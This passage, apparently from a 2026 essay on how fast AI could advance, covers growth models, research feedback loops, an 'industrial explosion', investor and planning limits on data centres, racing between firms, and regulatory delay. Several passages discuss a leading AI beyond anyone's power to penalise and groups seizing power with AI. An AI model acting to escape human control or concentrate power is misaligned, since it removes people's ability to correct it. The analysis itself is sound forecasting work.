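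Hanson's point about users has held up better. A company with millions of AI researchers might produce thousands of small insights in-house, but not the ones that come from customers trying to do real jobs. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) raise the similar possibility that research needs information only economic activity generates. Even a large number of "virtual Einsteins" would then eventually have to wait for the economy to grow.

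Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap widens if success depends on a few crucial design choices, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if someone can seize a valuable resource cheaply. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards, if they need inputs from each other, or if antitrust law stops anyone from winning too much. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added some factors of his own, so their dispute is about how much each factor matters for AI.

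The history Hanson cites shows the gap narrowing. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other, while farming and industry spread to many groups. Hanson attributes the change mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to share less than Engelbart did, because projects with different values, competing to be first to a great prize, have little reason to help each other. Anthropic's decision to redact METR's evidence, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers, slightly supports both views. It suggests that the information was worth copying and that a company can keep some of it from leaking.

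The two views have different implications for institutions. Contracts, antitrust law and courts work because somebody can penalise whoever ignores them. On Yudkowsky's view, nobody could penalise the leading AI once it was far enough ahead, and its behaviour would then depend on its own goals. He stressed that this need not be bad, since a mind more powerful than any other could still leave people alone. But institutions would have to act beforehand, by influencing who builds the system and what goals it has.

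In Hanson's view, the leading AI systems would still need suppliers, customers and partners, and would have reasons to keep the rules that let them deal with one another, including property rights. This safeguard is weaker than it may sound, because the suppliers and partners could also be AI systems, and rules that protect trade among machines need not give people much say.

### Hanson's growth model

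Hanson doubted that a single project would run away from the rest of the economy, but he did not doubt that growth could be fast. In a growth model he first drafted in 1998, computers can do the work of skilled people, and the economy's growth rate rises by a factor of ten or more. At first computers take only the jobs in which they have the greatest advantage. They make the remaining human work more productive, so wages rise. As computers get cheaper they take more jobs, until the effect of replacing people outweighs the effect of making them more productive. Wages can then fall as fast as computer prices.

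Trammell and Korinek use a version of this model to show when the replacement begins. Suppose that a third of income goes to the owners of equipment, and that a machine able to do one worker's job costs $400,000. Building such machines becomes a better investment than adding ordinary equipment for existing workers once the economy has more than $200,000 of equipment per worker. Equipment per worker rises as an economy gets richer, so the economy would eventually reach the threshold even if the machines never got better or cheaper. A breakthrough in AI that halved the machines' cost would halve the threshold.

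Land and other natural resources still limit growth when machines do all the work. Trammell and Korinek follow Hanson in assuming that natural resources earn a fixed share of income, which is below 5% today. In an economy with a constant population and technology that improves by 1% a year, output grows by about 1.5% a year while equipment earns a third of income. If machines do all the work and natural resources earn 5%, output grows by 20% a year. Growth is faster because extra machines no longer run short of workers to operate them, so reinvestment keeps almost all of its benefit.

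This arithmetic doesn't imply that any one project would lead. Anyone with money can buy the machines, and growth happens wherever people invest. But technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model, so the machines multiply without doing any research.

### Sectors that speed each other up

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a model with research in many sectors at once. As in the single-sector equation, each sector may slow down on its own as ideas get harder to find, but research and automation in one sector also make research in the others more productive.

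This example uses invented numbers for two sectors, software and chip technology. Each entry shows how much the pace of progress in one sector changes when the level of technology in that sector or the other rises by 1%.

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Pace of chip progress | +0.2% | +0.7% |

A technology's growth rate is its pace of improvement divided by its current level. With chips held fixed, software that is 1% better improves only 0.8% faster, so its growth rate falls. By the time software is a thousand times better, its growth rate is a quarter of what it was. The growth rate of chip technology on its own falls even more.

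If software improves by 3% and chips by 2%, the pace of software progress rises by 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3%. That matches the improvement in software itself, so software's growth rate stays constant. The same is true of chips, where the pace of progress rises by 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 2%. Two sectors that would each fizzle out alone can therefore keep each other growing at constant rates. If the 0.3 becomes 0.4, the pace of software progress rises by 3.2% instead of 3%. Software growth then accelerates, which makes chip growth accelerate too, and the growth rates never settle at constant values.

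The general test uses the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops. Growth is superexponential, which Davidson and colleagues call "explosive", if this number exceeds 1. It is exactly 1 in the original table and about 1.04 when the 0.3 link is raised to 0.4. Two sectors that would each slow down alone pass the test if the product of the links between them exceeds the product of their shortfalls. The shortfalls give 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The links give 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in the original table and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 after the change. If either link were zero, strengthening the other would not help, because the gains would never return to the sector where they began.

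Growth can be "explosive" in the technical sense used here without fitting years of progress into months. In the example with 0.4, once the two sectors have settled into a steady pattern, a further thousandfold improvement in software raises its growth rate by only about 22%. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense needs links well above the threshold.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a mathematical singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This suggests that the rest of the economy could contribute a great deal even while people still did most of its research. But the six-year figure assumes that past trends continue far beyond the range in which they have been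 observed.

Davidson and colleagues also include a second channel, in which higher output pays for more research. Trammell and Korinek's equations show how much this can help. If machines do all the research but output cannot grow enough without more people, the returns to research must exceed 1 for an explosion. If capital can partly make up for scarce workers and earns a third of income, the threshold falls to two thirds, because better technology raises output and the extra output buys more machines to do research.

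Cunningham and colleagues give a similar condition, in which the economic loops add to the loop inside AI research. By their figures, the inner loop contributes about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If the only economic loop ran through training compute, each point on the Epoch index would need to bring in about 7% more money for chips. This is imaginable for a single AI company, since leading companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors currently fund most of the spending, so the strength of this loop depends on what they expect. The loop looks much weaker for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

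The entries in such a table could stand for companies instead of sectors. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that if companies share improvements, AI research as a whole can amplify itself even when no single company's research does. Suppose four companies each have an internal loop of strength 0.6 and gain 0.15 from each of the other three. The total is 0.6 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.05, which is above the threshold. If all four kept their work secret, each loop's strength would be only 0.6, and its improvements would shrink with each round. Hanson valued leaks because they stop one competitor from dominating. Leaks may also make an explosion possible, so a policy that spreads AI knowledge widely could make power more equal and progress harder to slow.

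The gains could go to only a few owners even if the loop spans several sectors. One company could buy chip designers, factories and power stations until every link in the table was a transfer within the company. Export controls and supply contracts would then no longer apply to those links, though antitrust law still might.

### From chips to robots

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough probabilities for the software, chip technology and chip production loops. These probabilities apply only if AI has already taken over the work in question and nobody deliberately slows it down.

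| Loop | Returns to research (r) | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1 or slightly higher | 50% | |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts with estimated returns of about 5 to all hardware research inputs combined. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, the returns to thinking alone are about 3. Better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, which might double the figure to 6. Forethought then lowers it to about 4 because researchers make the easiest improvements first, and lowers it again because some experts think today's chip designs are approaching fundamental limits.

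When several loops operate together, Forethought adds up their returns and asks whether the total exceeds 1. Returns of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, would be enough together but not separately. Adding returns raises the combined probabilities, but Forethought's 75% for the first two loops is still below the 82.5% chance that at least one would work alone if they were independent. Forethought expects the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. For instance, all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence did little to help research.

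These are judgements in what Forethought calls a rough research note, and I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

Forethought estimates a 50% chance that AI progress can accelerate through software alone, and a 90% chance that it can through software, chip design and chip factories together. These figures imply a 40% chance that progress accelerates only with help from chip design or chip factories. In that case, the leading AI would depend on the chip industry, which today belongs to many firms in several countries.

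The chip production loop is the most likely to accelerate because robots can build robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, and if they also improve robot technology even slightly, output more than doubles. Forethought compares this to the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, largely because people chose to have fewer children even though they could have fed more. A robot economy would similarly stop accelerating if its owners stopped turning output into more robots.

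Forethought and others use the term "industrial explosion" for growth of this kind. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates its speed without assuming any new research. He uses American input-output tables from 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and assumes that machines can do all the work. He then uses a method developed by John von Neumann to calculate how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

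The reason is reinvestment. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because additional factories would have nobody to staff them. Once factories can also produce their own workers, it makes sense to build more of them. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing workers who cost $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. The economy would still take a year to double, because it would also have to duplicate its power stations, mines and factories, and robots are a small part of the total. For the same reason, making the robots and chips ten times more expensive would hardly change the doubling time.

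The doubling time is the shortest possible for an economy that already has its robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double from today's factories, and another two to double again. If people consumed half of the output, the later doublings would take 20 months instead of 12. His tables support the claim that machines could multiply quickly, but he assumes that they could do every job.

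### Machines that copy themselves and machines that improve themselves

Trammell and Korinek build their review around the distinction between automating production, which lets machines replicate themselves, and automating research, which lets them improve themselves. Binder's economy grows through replication, and the software loop grows through improvement. Either process can happen without the other, and replication is the more certain route to fast economic growth.

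If each machine can build one more machine a year, one machine becomes 32 after five years. This is ordinary exponential growth, though much faster than any economy has grown. If research also raises the number each machine can build to two in the second year, three in the third and so on, one machine becomes 720 over the same period. Trammell and Korinek find that, under almost any standard assumptions, growth speeds up dramatically once machines can replace workers in production, and that the share of income going to labour falls towards zero.

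The effects of automating research alone are less certain. In a well-known estimate for the whole economy, the returns to research are about one third, far below the threshold of 1. With that value and population growth of 1% a year, automating all research would raise long-run growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. The estimated returns are about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software. So the forecast depends heavily on whether research in AI and chips can speed up the rest of the economy or is held back by slower fields.

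Even with low returns, automated research could bring a large temporary burst. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The number of virtual researchers the chips could run has been doubling about every ten months. A burst of this size might be enough to invent the machines that automate production, after which growth would no longer depend on research alone.

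Markets could also weaken the research loop. In some growth models, a firm invests in an innovation because it will earn monopoly profits until somebody else produces a better one. If AI makes innovations arrive faster and faster, each monopoly lasts less time, and at some point the next innovation isn't worth paying for. In one such model, partly automating research lowers the growth rate. But this deters only those who need a profit from each innovation. A government might pay for the research anyway, and so might a company like UberTool, which plans to sell almost nothing until it has outgrown its rivals.

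### Fast AI in a slow economy

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI research could accelerate while the economy does not. They separate "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. An AI system could become extremely good at optimising code and proving theorems, and therefore at improving its successors, without getting much better at running a warehouse or negotiating a contract.

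Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep helping them. Suppose the loops inside AI research have a total strength of 1.1, which is above 1, so algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% improvement in algorithms makes further improvements 0.2% less effective at raising broad capabilities. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows. By the time algorithms are a thousand times more efficient, algorithmic progress is twice as fast as at the start, and progress in broad capabilities is half as fast.

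Such a split could arise because AI can improve fastest at work that computers can check, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration in these areas sooner than a broad one. But the split may not last, because a narrow system searching for better algorithms might discover one that can learn from few examples, which would help with almost everything.

The narrow acceleration could also be short. If AI can improve only some of the algorithms a model needs, the others eventually account for most of the compute. For example, if two processes each use half of the compute and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts to improve the remaining process too.

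A fast AI sector inside a slow economy would still buy its chips and electricity from outside, so suppliers and governments could interrupt it, but they might not realise that they needed to. Trammell and Korinek point out that an explosion which begins in software could barely show up in ordinary economic statistics until late. Cunningham and colleagues add that small differences in skill between AI companies could turn into large differences in power during an acceleration. A company could therefore gain a decisive lead in hacking or weapons research while output, wages and employment looked much as they had the year before.

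## How markets and states set the pace

Investors, planning boards, customers and competitors all affect the speed of AI progress, which no government has set. Few of them intend to. An investor who sells AI shares wants to avoid a loss, and a town that rejects a data centre usually wants lower electricity bills.

### Investors' expectations

Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of what AI companies spend. A loss of investor confidence can therefore cut their budgets quickly. Suppose a company takes in $10 billion a year from customers and spends $30 billion, with investors supplying the other $20 billion. If investors halve their contribution, spending falls by a third even if no customers leave.

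The setback might be short if revenue keeps growing as it has. Leading companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and at that rate customers alone could pay for a $30 billion budget a year later. A company that had planned to triple its spending too would then be only about a year behind, even if all its investors withdrew. But it is doubtful that revenue would keep tripling on a third of the planned spending, because customers pay for better models and the company needs the missing money to train them.

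Investors lost some confidence in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October, but by the end of the month investors were worried about the amount of spending. Five technology giants planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a drop of at least 10% from its peak.

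A lower share price matters when a company needs new money to build, though the chips it already has can keep running. Some companies need new money much more than others. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that during that day's trading, Amazon was down 2.5%, Google's parent company Alphabet 2%, and CoreWeave 12%. CoreWeave is one of the "neoclouds", smaller firms that borrow heavily to build data centres for AI. Its shares had lost at least half their value since 6 October, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Lenders who fear a default charge more or refuse to lend, and a neocloud then has to build less. Amazon and Alphabet can pay for much of their building with profits from other businesses. A loss of confidence would therefore probably slow the borrowers first, and could leave a larger share of the world's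 compute with the richest companies.

The giants may slow down as well. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst quoted in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026), now expects growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, though he still expects spending to "easily exceed" $1 trillion in 2027. If his figure covers much the same companies as the $828 billion, $1 trillion would be an increase of about a fifth. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. To keep that up with only a fifth more money, each dollar would have to buy about 2.7 times as much computing power as the year before. A fifth is the low end of what Ives expects, but compute growth could slow considerably even while spending rose.

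A lack of customers doesn't seem to be the constraint. Thoelcke (2026) notes in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that companies renting out chips report queues of customers stretching years ahead, even as analysts cut their AI spending forecasts.

Borrowing could make a slowdown much sharper. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), the Financial Policy Committee described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a customer that spends the money on its chips. If the customer fails, the chip maker loses both an investment and a buyer. The committee is concerned that such connections make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

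According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Many of these commitments are leases, purchase agreements and guarantees that support separate legal entities, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much a company might have to pay. The Bank warned that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. It also thinks AI borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make further AI borrowing more expensive and slow the boom somewhat.

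The Bank was assessing risks to the financial system and did not forecast AI progress. Share prices partly recovered in late November, and the trouble has so far not spread far into other markets. Contracts also delay the effect of a fall in confidence, because a company that has signed a long lease must keep paying for a data centre whatever its shares are worth. But if spending grew as fast as AI companies' revenue, investors could not fund it for long. If spending of $828 billion tripled every year, it would pass $22 trillion in 2029, a sizeable fraction of world output. One argument against a lasting acceleration, listed by Cunningham and colleagues, is that AI would have to make the economy grow fast enough to pay for its own research.

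### Permission to build

To build a data centre in the United States, even a company with enough money usually needs local officials to approve the use of the land, and a connection to an electricity grid that serves everyone nearby. Residents can object to both. Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years.

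Other counts are larger because they include delays. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks the opposition, lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in those same three months (*Q1 2026*, 2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter. For July to September, Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) cites figures from the climate company Relae showing that community opposition stopped 16 projects, up from 7 in the same quarter of 2025. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at about $64 billion.

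These figures don't show a steady rise during 2026, because the widest count fell by 40% between the first and second quarters and the doubling is a comparison with a year earlier. A delayed project may open only a few months late. But political opposition has clearly grown. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a ban. By September, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), some state and local governments were restricting data centres before any developer had proposed one. New York had begun the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use.

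In November, data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The votes took place in ten states, and voters were concerned about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Investors reacted to the results on 5 November, so the votes against new data centres also made them harder to finance.

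The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028 at risk. Pauses on that scale would noticeably slow the growth of computing power but would not come close to stopping it. If computing power is proportional to data centre capacity and would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold in the year, losing 30% of additions worldwide would reduce that growth to 2.6-fold. Computing power would then end the year about ten weeks behind schedule. The same loss every year for five years would put it about a year behind.

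The real loss could be smaller still, because companies can build elsewhere. Oreskovic quotes Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, who said the day after the election that every large cloud company was now asking whether it needed to build outside the United States. A developer might also win residents over by paying for its own power station, since few of them object to AI research itself. But moving abroad takes time, and a country that hosts the chips gains some influence over whoever uses them.

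### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that institutions will absorb AI slowly. It separates several stages that popular accounts treat as one. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own delays, and faster research does little to shorten the time organisations take to change.

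Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor if they changed nothing else. The large gains came when they redesigned buildings and jobs around electric power, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because safety rules and legal liability require evidence that takes time to collect. If they are right, AI could improve very quickly in the laboratory and still take decades to transform the economy.

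In the 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives had seen no effect from AI, and their forecasts also fit this view. On average, they expected AI to raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% and its output by 0.8% over the next three years. If productivity means output per worker, this implies about 0.6% fewer workers. These changes are far smaller than those in Binder's calculations, where the economy doubles in about a year.

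But executives' expectations don't predict very well what AI will be able to do, and for most of the past three years models were much weaker. People may also be using AI in ways their managers don't see. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers suggest that the benefit to consumers is substantially larger than the chatbot companies' revenue. So individuals may have adopted AI quickly while the organisations they work for changed very little, which is roughly what happened to the factory owners with their first electric motors.

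### Rivalry between firms and between states

Competition mostly discourages caution. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, treats it as a kind of natural selection. Firms grow largely by reinvesting the earnings they keep, so those that pay out less in wages, dividends and taxes can grow faster. They come to make up more of the economy whether or not their managers care about growth. Spending time and money on caution also slows growth, so the same process works against careful firms. Pueyo also argues that global markets have turned governments into competitors, which gives them their own reasons not to slow down their firms.

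The numbers in this example are invented. Two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back, and each cell shows how good the result is for both.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

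The danger of an accident changes this only if it is large enough. Suppose each company that races creates a risk that takes 0.9 points from *both* companies. A company still gains 1 point by racing and loses only 0.9 from the risk it adds, so both race. Each then bears the risk from its own racing and its rival's, and ends up with 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points. A company would hold back only if the risk from its own racing took more than 1 point from it. Its decision doesn't account for harm to its rival or the public.

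The table shows a single choice, but real companies compete for years. Each could hold back for as long as the others do, and start racing if one of them cheats. This works only if companies can detect cheating and have a later round in which to punish it. Secret research makes cheating hard to detect, and there would be no later round if the winner of an intelligence explosion gained the kind of lead that Yudkowsky expected. A government can also change the numbers in the table for its own firms, since a fine of more than 1 point for racing would make holding back the better choice. No court can reliably fine states, so rivalry between them is harder to restrain.

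Pueyo's argument is a thought experiment, and it is easier to show that rivalry *could* produce a race than to measure how much it has sped up AI development. The $828 billion could reflect companies racing each other into unprofitable spending, or simply an expectation that AI will be very profitable. Not every government is in the race. A county gains little if an American company beats a Chinese one, but its residents may pay more for electricity. This may help explain why much of the resistance to data centres has come from towns and states.

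### Brakes on use and brakes on research

Much of the evidence that nervous investors, hostile voters and slow organisations will limit any acceleration is about AI's use in the economy, and it may not apply to AI's use in AI development. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt an AI system for reading scans, its patients wait longer for the benefits, but an AI company does not have to wait for the hospital before using the same system to help develop the next one.

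In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, cultural resistance or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption *within the AI industry* by more than a couple of years once the necessary capabilities exist. The industry is lightly regulated and its staff like new technology. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she guesses that chip designers do the same. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over that work. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the industry by the time those capabilities exist, so switching to the latest systems would be quick.

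This is convincing for research on AI software. Cunningham and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, a very different pace from that in the executives' survey. The share may have started close to zero, so the hundredfold growth is weak evidence of how much research AI now does, but it does show how quickly an AI company can reorganise its own work.

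Cotra's argument is weaker for the physical parts of the industry. Power stations and large buildings are heavily regulated, and an AI company that can buy a chip designer still needs planning approval to build. She wrote in January 2026, ten months before the ballot votes, and she calls the length of the delay an open research problem. The importance of a couple of years' delay also depends on when it comes. If it comes before AI can take over the research, it gives governments extra time by postponing an explosion, but doesn't make the explosion any slower once it starts.

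Slow adoption can hold back research by reducing the money available for it. If hospitals and banks buy little, AI companies earn less and can afford fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even minor obstacles to selling AI models will slow progress if it still depends on growing compute. Investors can cover the shortfall as long as they expect customers to come. Slow adoption therefore holds back research most when investors lose that confidence, which could happen suddenly.

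A company short of chips can also protect its research to some extent by diverting compute from customers. If a third of its compute goes to research and the rest serves customers, it could triple its research compute by turning every customer away. It can do this only once, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. A company might still accept that loss if it thought it was close to an intelligence explosion, and a government that was funding the company might insist on the switch.

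A shortage of new compute would slow AI research by an amount that depends on the strength of the research's feedback loop. If that strength stays constant and below 1, a financial crisis or a wave of moratoriums that halved the growth of staff and compute would eventually halve the pace of algorithmic progress too. If the strength is above 1, progress would keep accelerating on the chips that companies already had. Investors and voters could therefore slow AI research for years, then quickly lose much of that influence if the strength rose above 1, because refusing planning permission only stops a company from adding chips, and even a bankruptcy usually passes the existing ones to a new owner.

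## How much time institutions have to adapt

Investors and voters can slow AI down within weeks, usually without meaning to. Governing it deliberately takes longer, because somebody has to notice a problem, draft a rule, win a vote and hire people to enforce it. Whether that is too slow depends on how much AI advances in the meantime.

### Counting doublings

A simple way to compare the two speeds is to divide an institution's delay by the time AI takes to double in capability:

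doublings during the delay = institutional delay ÷ doubling time

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021, and it entered into force about 39 months later, in August 2024. METR's time horizon measures AI capability in hours of skilled human work. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about eleven times in 39 months.

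The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours. If the trend held for another 39 months, the horizon would double about eleven times, growing about 1,800-fold to roughly 25 years of full-time work.

| Process | Duration | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim rules on generative AI (2023), draft to entry into force | 4 months | 1.1 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 10.8 |
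| One term of an American president | 48 months | 13.3 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to first duties for makers of general-purpose models | 51 months | 14.2 |

China's rules were so much faster mainly for political reasons, since government agencies issued them without having to persuade a parliament or 27 member states. The AI Act's 39 months are therefore a fairly slow example of how long institutions take to act.

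These figures apply today's doubling time to a future law. For most of the time the EU was working on the AI Act, the doubling time was nearer seven months, judging by the trend Chan and colleagues report. That makes five or six doublings, or about a fiftyfold increase. Even this growth outpaced the draft. The 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

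Many more than eleven doublings could also occur before a future law took effect. If the first took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the equation would fit infinitely many doublings into 36 months, three months before the law entered into force. If no doubling could take less than a month, there would still be about 25 by the time the law entered into force.

### What the count leaves out

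Increasing task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that nearly all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends this point to every measure of AI capability. Eleven doublings of task length might greatly change what a regulator has to deal with, or change it fairly little.

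The doubling time looks reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would leave the count between about ten and twelve.

It is less clear how well the horizon applies to ordinary work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project, and its tasks mostly have clear right answers. The November update added tasks that need more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

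Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant, institutions would have some extra time, but the count wouldn't change. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months and then improve just as fast. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the count for real work is well below eleven, though four months at one company is a short record.

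The calculation assumes that institutions do nothing until a new law is in place. But courts can apply existing law on the first day, and a rule that makes companies pay for the harm they cause doesn't need rewriting each time a model improves. The calculation is most worrying for rules that describe particular abilities, and for harms that can't be repaired.

### A century of change in a decade

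MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the pressure on institutions to come from technology in general as well as from AI. They argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their reasoning starts with the growth of research effort:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. The number of AI copies that developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. More efficient software accounts for a factor of 10, and additional chips for a factor of 2.5.
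3. This makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total effort grows at close to the AI rate.
4. Fitting a century of progress into a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end of it, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find.
5. In a conservative scenario, with no further growth in training compute and no software feedback loop, effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold over the decade.

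They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, because some experiments can't be hurried. That leaves a margin of a thousand.

The margin is less comfortable than it looks, because even a thousand times more thinking doesn't help a field that can't advance without more experiments. Scarce compute raises the same difficulty for AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average across fields is what counts, and that mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply much of the progress. That seems right, but it means the century's progress would be rather uneven across fields. Governments might face several decades' worth of new software and cyberweapons before they had the new medicines.

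MacAskill and Moorhouse's second claim, that human deliberation won't speed up to match, needs much less modelling. They imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten. In that compressed century, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. History would take the same course if everything sped up equally, but people would still think, argue and learn at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at its normal pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

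If technology changed ten times as fast as usual, more than thirty years' worth of change would happen in the 39 months that the AI Act took.

### What can wait and what can't

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that governments could leave some problems for more capable AI to solve. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value shortly before AI can do it far better. But a group might manage to seize a country with only moderately capable AI, and the more capable systems that came later would then be working for that group. Elections and treaties also take years, so whoever holds office when an intelligence explosion begins may well still hold it when the main decisions come up.

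Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country values its share of the world's future resources by the square root of that share, so that each additional part is worth less to it than the one before. A guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 0.2, so the country would sign an agreement to share. Once it has won, sharing would reduce the value of its holdings from 1 to about 0.45, and it has no selfish reason to sign. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) makes a similar case for agreeing on redistribution early, while the outcome is still behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a "veil of ignorance".

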